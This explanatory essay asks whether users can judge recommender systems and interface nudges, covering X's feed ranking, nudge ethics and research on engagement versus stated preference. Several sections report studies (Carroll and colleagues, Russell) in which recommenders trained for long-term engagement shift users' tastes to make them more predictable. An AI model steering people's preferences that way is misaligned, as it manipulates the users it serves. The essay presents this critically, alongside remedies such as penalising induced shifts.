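# Can users evaluate recommender systems and interface nudges?

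## How recommendations and interface nudges steer choices

A recommender system is software that selects items from a larger pool and orders them for a particular person. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, streaming services use them to suggest films and songs, and social networks use them to fill the feed, the scrolling column of posts users see when they open the app. Most large recommender systems contain a ranking model, which has learned from records of past behaviour to score each candidate item for each user. The buttons, menus and default settings of the surrounding interface also affect what people read, watch or buy.

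Jesse and Jannach (2020) note in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* that recommendations help people find things they like and spare them an overload of choice, but also serve the provider's goals, such as sales and engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time). The same list often serves both the user and the provider. When it does not, the user has reason to want to know, and the chance of finding out depends first on how much of the process the screen shows.

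### Collecting and filtering the candidates

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large system to follow through its stages because the company has published much of the code behind its main feed, "For You". When a user opens the feed, X's servers first collect candidate posts, about 1,700 of them in the 2025 code, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, and X finds them by searching the whole network. X (2026) describes this search in the notes to its May release. One neural network turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of numbers. The system multiplies the user's list with each post's list, entry by entry, adds up the products, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

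A post that is left out of the candidate pool cannot appear, however well it would have scored later, and nothing on the screen shows the user that it was left out.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Some of these filters carry out the user's instructions, and a person who mutes a word can look for it afterwards. Others work without the user's knowledge. After ranking, further rules remove spam, violent material and the like, and they are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August 2026 code with the help of AI, counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the viewer follows the account that posted. So a post can appear in one person's feed but be removed from another's, and the second person isn't told it was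 removed.

### The scoring rule

The posts that survive the first filters go to the ranking model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots) that X adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The model gives no general verdict on a post. It estimates, for this viewer and this post, the probability of each of a list of actions. X named fifteen in May, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post; JOPR finds about sixty in the August code. A simple formula turns the probabilities into one number:

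score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Likes, replies and shares carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. It has two posts and three actions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for a tap on "not interested".

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 2 |
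|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.16. Post B scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.22 and ranks first, although this viewer is less likely to like it and three times as likely to dismiss it. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 10 to 2 and keeps the same posts, viewer and predictions, A scores 0.08 and B scores −0.02, so A ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 7.

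The app doesn't show the weights, but since August 2026 a determined reader has been able to look them up in X's public code. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the code now includes the parameters that weigh the signals. Antipov (2026) lists them for the Russian trade press in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. With these weights, A ranks first in the invented example, scoring 0.014 to B's −0.089.

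Each published weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and began to claim, wrongly, that one report cancels out 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's developers added a note the next day to explain what the weights multiply. An average viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so without a large negative weight, the probability of a report would barely affect the sum.

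Even when read correctly, a weight is a judgment about which behaviour counts as success. A high reply weight favours posts that draw replies, and the formula has a single term for replies, whether grateful or angry. X seems to have run into this problem. Mick, a user who reads each code release with an AI model's help, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X has begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because the last switch for it is missing from the public code.

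Some signals, such as viewing time, require no tap. JOPR finds that in the August code, each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004 to the score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. JOPR warns that this calculation uses only the coefficients and doesn't show how the terms compare in a real feed. Still, people who have never pressed a button on a certain kind of post may see more of it because they scroll slowly.

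### Reordering and display

X makes further adjustments after computing the weighted sum. In JOPR's reading, it multiplies the score of an author's second post in the list by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and so on down to a floor of 0.25, to keep one prolific account from filling the feed. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score. In the invented example with the reply weight at 10, if B came from such an account, its score would fall to 0.165, still just ahead of A's 0.16. If B were instead its author's second post in the list, its score would fall to 0.1375, behind A's. Another step moves similar posts apart, and another can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

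The system then selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares if late visibility checks remove some. X adds adverts last, and can reorder the ordinary posts again to put suitable ones next to the adverts. Refreshing within three minutes may bring back much the same list, because the servers can reuse recent scores.

The user sees a column of posts and can tell which comes first, who wrote it and which items are adverts. The scores stay on the server, as do the rejected candidates, which outnumber the displayed posts by at least forty to one. Without them, the user cannot see what feed other weights or filters would have produced.

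### Choice architecture, nudges and dark patterns

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the behavioural economics terms "choice architecture" and "nudge" in a 2008 book, from which Jesse and Jannach take their definitions. Choice architecture is "the environment in which people make decisions", which on a screen means the order of the options, the defaults, the wording, and the effort each option takes. A nudge is a change to that environment that shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. The stock example is a school cafeteria that moves healthy food to where pupils reach first but still sells chips.

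Jesse and Jannach argue that recommender systems nudge users just by making recommendations. A designer has to put some option first, so no presentation is neutral. A ranked list gives some items the best positions, which nudge researchers already class as "positioning", and leaves most items out, which they class as "hiding". Jesse and Jannach collected 87 nudging mechanisms from 63 papers and found that an ordinary filter-and-rank system, like those of Amazon or Netflix, contains fourteen of them before anyone adds a nudge on purpose. These fourteen include reducing effort, grouping options into categories and showing what other people chose. Most of the user studies in their survey found that at least one of the nudges tested had an effect.

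The argument that recommendations are nudges holds for position and effort but is weaker elsewhere. Jesse and Jannach concede two difficulties. First, some definitions require a nudge to preserve freedom of choice, and a system that filters an item out entirely may not do so. People can usually still find a missing post on a social network by searching for it, but they seldom search for something they don't know exists. Second, Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to help people choose better, and a ranking tuned for engagement need not do that. The cafeteria manager also has a particular dish in mind, whereas the engineer who sets a reply weight wants more replies and has no view on which post should get them. This last difference matters little for judging the influence on users, since position affects what people read whether or not anybody chose the top item.

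If a nudge does not have to benefit the user, the term covers both helpful and harmful designs. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices against their own interest. Jesse and Jannach's closest example is an airline website that uses nudging techniques to sell travellers extras they do not need. They add that, on a strict reading of Thaler and Sunstein, this would not be a nudge. Helpful and harmful designs can use the same technique. A pre-ticked box may enrol an employee in a pension or a passenger in an insurance policy, and the difference is whether the person is better off as a result.

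### Steering by selection and steering by design

A platform can change what people see, or it can change how easily they act on it. X does the first when it favors posts by mutual followers, which changes the posts shown but not the interface. JOPR reports that if the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. If a mutual follower had written invented post B, its score under the August weights would rise from −0.089 to 0.36, well ahead of A.

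Interface design can steer choices without changing the recommendation scores. X has a second feed, "Following", for accounts the user chose, but Social Media Today reported in *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* (January 2026) that the company had made its ranked feed, For You, the default for everyone. Anyone can switch, but people who never think about it get the ranked feed. Autoplay works similarly, since the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. Placement is the choice of where things appear. For example, X puts a box of accounts to follow in the sixth slot of the feed. Friction is the effort an action requires. A "not interested" button two menus deep will get less use than one beside the post.

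Recommendations and interface nudges influence each other, because the ranking model learns from behaviour that the interface helped to produce. JOPR suggests that likes carry so little weight partly because they take only one tap. With autoplay on, a video can keep playing after the viewer has left the room, and a system trained on viewing time may count those minutes as interest.

### Why learned ranking models resist inspection

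Older advice-giving software followed written rules, and its makers could record which rules it had applied and show them to the user. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, by Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, contrasts this with the two techniques that replaced it, matrix factorisation and deep neural networks. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a row of numbers, called latent factors, which the training process finds because they predict behaviour well and to which nobody has given a meaning. Deep neural networks contain a great many weights between nodes that have no obvious meaning either. (These learned weights are separate from the handful in the scoring formula, which engineers set by hand.) Even the miniature model that X released for demonstration is an archive of about 3 gigabytes, room for several hundred million numbers at four bytes each, and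 X writes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system. No line in such a model states that a post suits a reader because of its subject. Any reason for the match is spread across the whole calculation. Platforms also retrain their models on new behaviour, so last month's findings may not hold for this month's model. They frequently adjust their hand-set ranking weights too, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, which was written about an earlier release. By Mick's reading, X's weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by early December.

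### The checks open to a user

A user who has only the app can still do four things. They can notice that the app steers choices by ranking a feed, presetting a default or making one button easier to reach than another, although Jannach and colleagues suspect that many people who read the news feeds of large social networks do not know that the content is personalised. They can judge whether the recommended posts, films or purchases were worth the time or money. They can read any explanation the system offers and consider whether it is true, although often the only text is a label such as "Recommended for you". And they can test the controls by pressing "not interested", muting a topic or switching the feed, and then watching whether the recommendations change.

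## Setting the standard: better off by whose judgment?

Before testing a recommender system, a user has to decide what would count as passing. Three claims are easy to confuse: that an item suits the user, that the system pursues the user's interests, and that using it leaves the user better off. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

Suppose a woman watches cooking videos on her phone until midnight and enjoys every one. The platform may still have picked them to sell advertising, which brings in most of social media platforms' revenue, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Her enjoyment also doesn't settle whether she is better off than if she had gone to bed at ten.

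A user can judge whether a video suits her by watching it. Whether the system pursues her interests depends on what its designers built it to maximise, which she can't see on the screen. Whether it leaves her better off depends on how she would have spent the evening without it, and on someone's opinion of which evening was better. She is the obvious person to ask, but she may answer differently at midnight, the next morning and a year later.

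### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein had to answer the same question about nudges, and proposed in their book that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". By this standard, the customers judge whether a nudge in the cafeteria makes them better off, even if the manager has views on diet. Sunstein (2017) explained in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the goal is welfare, and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it.

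He was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who had argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that the phrase has two meanings and that the book switches between them.

On one reading, a person's judgment is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Sugden objects that nobody has an independent way to find out what that would be. An expert who is sure that obesity is bad for people infers that obese people must be making some error, and credits them with a "latent" preference for eating less that is actually the expert's own judgment. Even without errors, a person may not have a single preference. A customer whose reasoning is faultless may still take cake when cake is displayed first and salad when salad is, in which case she has no preference between them that is independent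 of the display.

On the other reading, people actually hold the judgment but fail to act on it. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests got what they wanted, but he doubts that such cases are common. He imagines Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows the dietary advice and eats cake anyway, and drafts eight explanations she might give. In one, she admits that she had resolved not to eat cake and couldn't resist. In others, she says that she loves sweet food and doesn't want to live to a great age, or that she plans to eat better in a few years, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long. Sugden guesses, without a survey, that most people would pick an explanation that admits no fault. Many people who scroll late at night could give similar explanations.

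Sunstein replied that the criterion works well in two large groups of cases. In the first, people have a clear goal before anyone nudges them, like a heart patient who wants to take his pills and is glad of a text reminder. In the second, people know that they lack self-control and welcome help, like a smoker who quits after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said they did.

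Sunstein concedes that his criterion runs into difficulty when people had no preference until the nudge gave them one. In his example, Mary's default health insurance plan is cheap with thin cover, and she is content with it. In a parallel world, the default is an expensive plan with fuller cover, and she is content with that too, so both defaults meet the criterion. Sunstein says that choice architects must then examine people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people select when they have to choose for themselves. He adds that the criterion still excludes nudges whose results people dislike.

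Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answered that even the contentment may not last. He uses another of Sunstein's examples, in which Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasizes what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that Thomas reads a website emphasizing the risks shortly before surgery, and now wishes he had refused. Because Thomas's judgment depends on the context, nobody can use it to decide which context to put him in.

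Sugden also discounts the survey because its question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge, and asked about any issue, large or small. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locks gamblers out for a fixed period. Gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900.

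Sugden seems right about people with no settled view, and Sunstein grants much of the point. For example, a newcomer to X starts in the ranked feed and may be happy with it, but she might have been just as happy with the chronological feed if that had been the default. Her approval is therefore weak evidence for either feed. Regret about the hour she spent would be stronger evidence, although regret can also depend on when someone asks her. This makes the criterion more useful for identifying bad systems than for confirming that a system is good.

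### Why behaviour is a poor stand-in for judgment

Platforms seldom ask people for their judgment. Instead, they infer what people want from their recorded behavior, an approach economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show how this inference can be wrong even when a platform aims only to improve its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may love chips, or may wish the host would take the bowl away.

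The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how the impulsive self will behave. Four quantities determine the outcome:

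- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that it has had enough, but the user keeps going until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding up the two phases gives:

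expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
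| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two changes each lengthen the session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other removes most of it, but a platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them. If its engineers keep raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where the user sees ten items and gains nothing. Past that point the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero benefit. A browser plug-in that re-ranks the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only behavioural data.

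Moreish content isn't always bad. If the videos that keep people watching are also worth more to them on reflection, session length and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model makes two assumptions that a user may want to question. The first is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which Jane might dispute. Sugden notes that people can regard a broken resolution as spontaneity and endorse it when thinking calmly. The second is that the reflective self can correctly estimate what a visit is worth, so nobody in the model opens the app expecting to lose. The harm it describes is missing the benefit that a better feed would have provided. But people who underestimate how long they will stay could end up worse off than if they had never opened the app.

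### What users said about Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap between behaviour and judgment among 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions the author expressed and what emotions they felt. They also answered questions about the political tweets.

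Participants liked the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so by that measure they preferred it.

The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more partisan hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Reading them made people feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17). Readers felt happier, as the researchers had expected, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, when the researchers had expected those three emotions to decrease.

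Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, but people asked what they want to see may ask for a feed that agrees with them. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feed also did not significantly improve readers' feelings about either side.

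This complicates the idea that people's reflective preferences are wiser than their impulses. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

The evidence for the stated-preference result is also weaker than for the rest of the study. The analysis was exploratory, and the pool held only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil tweets by political opponents that people would welcome. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study also captured each feed at a single moment, under a ranking system that X has since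 replaced.

One way to reduce the drawback is to combine users' wishes with another value. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. Northwestern University (2026) describes a larger comparison of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and a "diversified" one that demoted super-posters and probably toxic posts. Researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

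*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice and use of such values as a problem for several disciplines. Engineers have already adjusted working recommenders for diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy, mostly by training classifiers on human-labelled examples. They have addressed these problems one at a time and have seldom involved users. Sugden's complaint about nudges applies here too, because if engineers choose the value, they also judge whether the user is better off.

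### When recommendations change the judge

So far the user's values have stayed the same, even when she acted against them. A recommender may also change what she wants, which is called a preference shift. Suppose she values a cooking video at 5 and an outrage video, made to provoke anger, at 1. The system shows her one outrage video a day for thirty days, and by the end she values cooking at 2 and outrage at 6. Whether the month was a success by her own judgment depends on whether she uses her earlier or later values. Under her earlier values, the outrage videos were worth 30 points and a daily cooking video would have brought 150, while under her later values the totals are 180 and 60.

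*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Researchers commonly describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible "cognitive states" for the person. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function. An action can change the world, the person's cognitive state, or both.

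They call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could end up with. The user with the cooking videos is an example, because her earlier values favour cooking videos every day and her later ones favour outrage every day.

The ambiguity can't be resolved from the numbers alone. Suppose the outrage videos had been chemistry lectures, which bored her at first but which she came to love. Every figure could be the same, yet most people would call the month a success. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling one of their own examples with a different story but the same mathematical structure, so that an influence that looked sinister becomes welcome.

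### Initial, current, final or reflective judgment

Three possible standards can be computed for the example if a month of cooking doesn't change the user's values and a month of outrage steadily raises the value she places on outrage from 1 to 6. The calculation also assumes that a 6 means as much to her after the month as before it. That is a large assumption, because the month may have changed how she uses the scale. Other people's ratings also influence hers.

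| Whose values count | Month of cooking | Month of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Those she started with | 150 | 30 |
| Those she holds each day | 150 | 105 |
| Those she ends up with | 150 | 180 |

Judging by initial values seems to protect her from being talked into things, but it also prevents her from changing her mind, and it would have ruled out the chemistry lectures. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would want conspiracy videos if he were one. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, the initial standard favours showing him such videos for ever, and even drawing him back if he loses interest.

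A system that serves someone's initial values may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. A system that serves his ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even as his values change and, judged by his new values, he grows steadily more miserable.

If each day is judged by that day's values, a system can raise its total by changing the user's values. This standard also sounds reasonable, since the person living through the day is the one affected. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement in effect use it, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. In the example, cooking leads by 45 points after a month. From then on, outrage videos earn 6 points a day where cooking would have earned 5, so outrage draws level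 on day 75 and leads after that. A system that plans a hundred days ahead therefore changes her tastes, while one that plans thirty days ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the best long-run average after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

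Shortening a recommender's planning horizon doesn't stop it from influencing users, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but erodes users' trust over time, so only a system optimized for longer-term results is rewarded for avoiding it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

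Judging by final values is appealing because people often learn from experience what is good for them. But it gives the system the most freedom, because the user's earlier objections don't count. In Bob's case, it favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist even when the system takes only one step.

A more demanding form of hindsight would require the user to reflect, knowing how the feed changed her tastes and what else she might have watched. This is better than just a rating at the end of the month because she can say that she likes outrage now and wishes she didn't. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express this, since its reward functions score events and not changes in the user's values.

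Reflection has its own problems. The feed has already changed the person who is reflecting, and she never lived through the month of cooking. Someone must also decide how much information and calm the reflection requires. If it requires complete information and no bias, the standard becomes the ideal chooser that Sugden rejected. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar standard, in which a designer picks one reward function as correct, and note that picking it is already a moral choice.

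A user can judge a feed a little better if she writes down what she wants from it before she starts using it. A month later, she can compare the note with her current opinion. If the two differ, she knows that her opinion has changed, but not whether the feed caused the change or which opinion is the better standard.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. The system may act only if every one of those selves would like the result at least as much as having no system at all. If the woman would otherwise have found cooking videos for herself, the rule forbids showing her outrage content, because her earlier self would object, but it allows showing her better cooking videos. The rule often forbids the system from doing anything, as it does in Bob's case. They compare eight standards in all, and each either permits unwanted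 influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, has warned that an AI system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. For example, a predictable user is easier to satisfy because the system can show her what she will click and little else.

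In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated recommenders that change their users' tastes. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user gets more from items that line up with it. Tastes start near 130 degrees. Users choose partly at random, but less so when their tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from users with those tastes. Tastes also drift towards whatever the user expects the feed to offer. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that considered only the next step did the same to a lesser degree.

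The paper's remedy is to compare users' new tastes with the tastes they started with and those they would have developed with a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers used all three sets of tastes to score the items users chose, then trained another recommender to do well on all three at once.

| Recommender | Scored by current tastes | Scored by initial tastes | Scored by random-feed tastes |
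|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender does best when judged by the tastes it produced, but the choices it led users to make had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes they began with. The penalty corrects this but cuts the engagement score by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

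Real platforms can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from past recommendations and choices, and to predict how those tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained on these predictions did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The method works only if its assumption about how tastes lead to choices is accurate enough, and the simulated users were simpler than real people.

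The simulation shows that Russell's argument is coherent and that a penalty can help where the problem exists. It can't show how common the problem is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender gains by making users predictable. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of this kind of unwanted influence occurs in practice.

The audit of Twitter doesn't show how users' tastes changed over time, since it compared feeds at one moment. The large field experiments on feeds measured political attitudes, which can stay the same while a person's viewing narrows. A platform's own prediction records would not be enough either. If its predictions of a user's clicks improve over a year, she may have become more predictable, or the model may have learned more about tastes she always had.

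To separate the two, a platform would have to randomly assign people to different recommenders for months and occasionally offer everyone the same varied set of items. If people who had used one recommender chose from that set more predictably than the rest, and the platform had equally good data on everyone, the recommender would be the likely cause. An individual user can't run this test because she has only one history with the feed.

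## Noticing that one is being steered

A user has to notice that a system is steering her before she can ask whether it steers her well. Most shoppers know why supermarkets put sweets by the till. A user may likewise know in general that shops and apps arrange what people see, but still not notice it on the screen in front of her.

### Knowing the method and spotting the instance

The philosopher Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Under "type interference transparency", people know that a government or company uses a certain kind of technique, while under "token interference transparency", they can recognise each use of it as it happens.

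Bovens imagines a government that wants to reduce obesity and splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to see them. If the government announced the policy beforehand, viewers would know the type of technique but still couldn't tell when it was acting on them. Thaler and Sunstein object even to announced subliminal images, because nobody can monitor them. But they approve of the rearranged cafeteria, so Bovens concludes that they must want people to be able to spot each nudge.

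Taken literally, that would require a sign beside the food telling customers that the healthy snacks come first because people tend to take what they reach first. Bovens thinks such a sign would weaken the nudge, since these techniques "work best in the dark". He settles for a weaker condition, that a watchful person could in principle spot each nudge, work out its purpose and complain if the government had overstepped. Viewers can't spot subliminal images, so voters who permitted them for health messages couldn't tell whether the government had started adding adverts for its own re-election. Specialists with equipment might catch it, but Bovens thinks ordinary people should be able to as well, especially those who voted against being nudged.

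A ranked feed meets this condition less well than the cafeteria does. Anyone who reads X's published code can learn that predicted replies raise a post's rank, which is knowledge of the type of influence. But a user can't tell whether the third post in her feed is there because of the reply weight, a mutual follow or her own slow scrolling. A watchful cafeteria customer can see the cake behind the salad, but a user can't see the posts her feed rejected. Interface nudges usually pass Bovens's test more easily, because anyone who looks can see a pre-ticked box or an autoplaying video.

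### Nudges that work with and without attention

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, set a stricter standard than Bovens does. They call a nudge transparent if an ordinary person affected by it, not just an unusually watchful one, could reasonably be expected to work out from the nudge itself both what it is for and how it works.

They also distinguish nudges that lead to a deliberate choice from those that change behaviour without any decision, though all nudges first act on automatic mental processes. The two distinctions give a four-cell grid, shown here with one of their examples in each cell.

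| | People can work out the nudge | People can't work out the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| **Leads to a deliberate choice** | "Look right" painted on a London street | A doctor words the risks so as to favour one treatment |
| **Changes automatic behaviour** | An airline plays relaxing music during boarding | A cafeteria removes its trays so that diners waste less food |

Hansen and Jespersen reserve the charge of manipulation, in the everyday sense of something underhand, for the right-hand column.

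The same device can fall in different cells. They count a printer's double-sided default as transparent, because anyone who prints a document sees the result, but an organ-donation default as non-transparent, because few people have thought about what the form assumes if they leave it alone. Features of recommender interfaces can be sorted into the same cells. A reminder that a viewer has been watching for two hours belongs in the top left. A shop's hint that stock is running low belongs in the top right if it leads shoppers to choose on premises they can't check. Autoplay belongs in the bottom left, since viewers see the next episode begin and can guess why. The order of a personalised list belongs in the bottom right, at least for people who don't know that it is personalised.

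In the bottom-left cell, people tend to understand the nudge too late to stop it from working. Hansen and Jespersen give the example of a text that tells readers they are now breathing manually. Readers see through the trick at once, but by then it has worked. Similarly, someone can recognise autoplay every evening and still be three minutes into the next episode before she decides whether she wanted to watch it.

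Hansen later tightened the definition in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, so that people must also be able to work out who designed the nudge. This is often the hardest part online. A shopper may see that a page promotes one brand of kettle but not know whether the shop or the manufacturer wanted the promotion.

### A nudge with no fixed form

People learn to recognise a pre-ticked box because one pre-ticked box looks much like another. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues in *'Hypernudge'* (2016) that systems driven by large amounts of personal data work differently. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which forces the driver to do anything. The hump stays in place and affects every vehicle alike, including ambulances. If a driver ignores a Google Maps instruction to turn left, the software calculates a new route from her position and the current traffic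 and gives her another instruction.

Yeung calls this kind of steering a hypernudge. The software keeps changing the choices it offers a person in response to her behaviour, changes in her surroundings and trends across all users. It also sends the data back to the company for other uses. A single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time. Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in posts would change what those users posted. Critics accused the company of failing to tell the users. A user in that experiment would have seen an ordinary column of friends' posts, with no unaltered feed to compare it with.

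In *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, Stuart Mills (2022) considers the term too loose and defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". Personalisation alone doesn't qualify. He describes a programme that texted American school students about their applications for student aid, with different messages for those who hadn't started, were halfway through or had finished. A student could probably work out that rule after two or three texts. A feed uses many more kinds of data, including other people's behaviour, and changes much faster.

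Mills also points out that a driver who takes a speed hump at full speed is done with it, whereas if a user scrolls past a recommended video, the platform treats that as information and offers another. She has to keep declining unless she leaves the service, along with any friends she has there. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance. Noticing one attempt to steer her helps little, because the next one will look different.

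Google Maps is an odd example of hidden steering, though. The driver chose the destination, hears every instruction and soon finds out whether the route worked, so constant updating does not by itself make steering hard to notice. The user of a feed is worse off because she never specified a goal and can't see how the feed chooses posts, so she can't tell when it diverts her. She can still learn to recognise the setting, which in Bovens's terms means knowing the type of steering but not the token. For example, she can remember that one tab is ranked and another is chronological, even if she can't say what the ranking did to any one post.

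### What Facebook users had noticed

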